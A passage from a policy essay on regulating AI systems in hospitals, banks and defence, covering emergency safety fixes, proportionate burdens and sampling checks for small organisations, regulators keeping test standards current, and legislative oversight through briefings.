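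Because delay can also lead to deaths, the rule should let a hospital install an urgent safety fix at once and send the evidence afterwards, but only if the old version is dangerous and switching it off would be worse.

Small organisations should have less paperwork, but their patients and borrowers should be protected by the same error limits as everyone else. The vendor could pay for the main test once, and each user would check whether the result holds locally. A credit union with 2,000 loan applications a year might spend 25 hours reviewing 100 decisions, at 15 minutes each. If it found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%. This review would probably reveal a serious local fault, but it wouldn't replace the vendor's evidence.

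Any threshold should depend on the possible harm, unlike the 500-user test in the 2026 defence act. Public money can help small suppliers meet the same standard. The Senate committee's 2027 bill included grants to help small contractors pay for a cybersecurity certificate, and a similar scheme could pay for AI tests. The test hubs in the final defence bill might also save small companies from building their own ranges.

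### Keeping standards current without new laws

A statute should contain the rules that rarely change, such as who has each duty, who reviews the evidence, and who can stop a system. The regulator can set error limits and test methods in regulations. The law should require the regulator to review those limits and methods on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, and earlier if incident reports reveal a new kind of failure. The House's incident programme has a modest version of this review, since its annual reports would include recommended changes to testing and procurement.

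Regulators can also adopt standards from outside bodies, as the FDA did with ISO 13485. But an American agency adopts a specific edition, so a later edition has no legal force until the agency amends its rule. The law could let the agency make that change after a short public consultation. An old standard should stay in force until its replacement is ready. The EU's AI Act, for example, could have included basic tests that applied until the delayed harmonised standards arrived.

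Legislators would still need to check that regulators were keeping up. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of certain milestones in its work assessing AI models. Basumallik and colleagues suggest using such briefings more widely, because AI capabilities and risks can change suddenly.

The law should also stop regulators from leaving out a technology because it is new, as the bank guidance and the Pentagon's testing manual do with generative AI. A general duty to produce evidence could apply whenever no specific method exists. A bank that wanted to use a new kind of agent would then have to propose its own test, explain what the test might miss and get its supervisor's agreement before the agent handled a real application.
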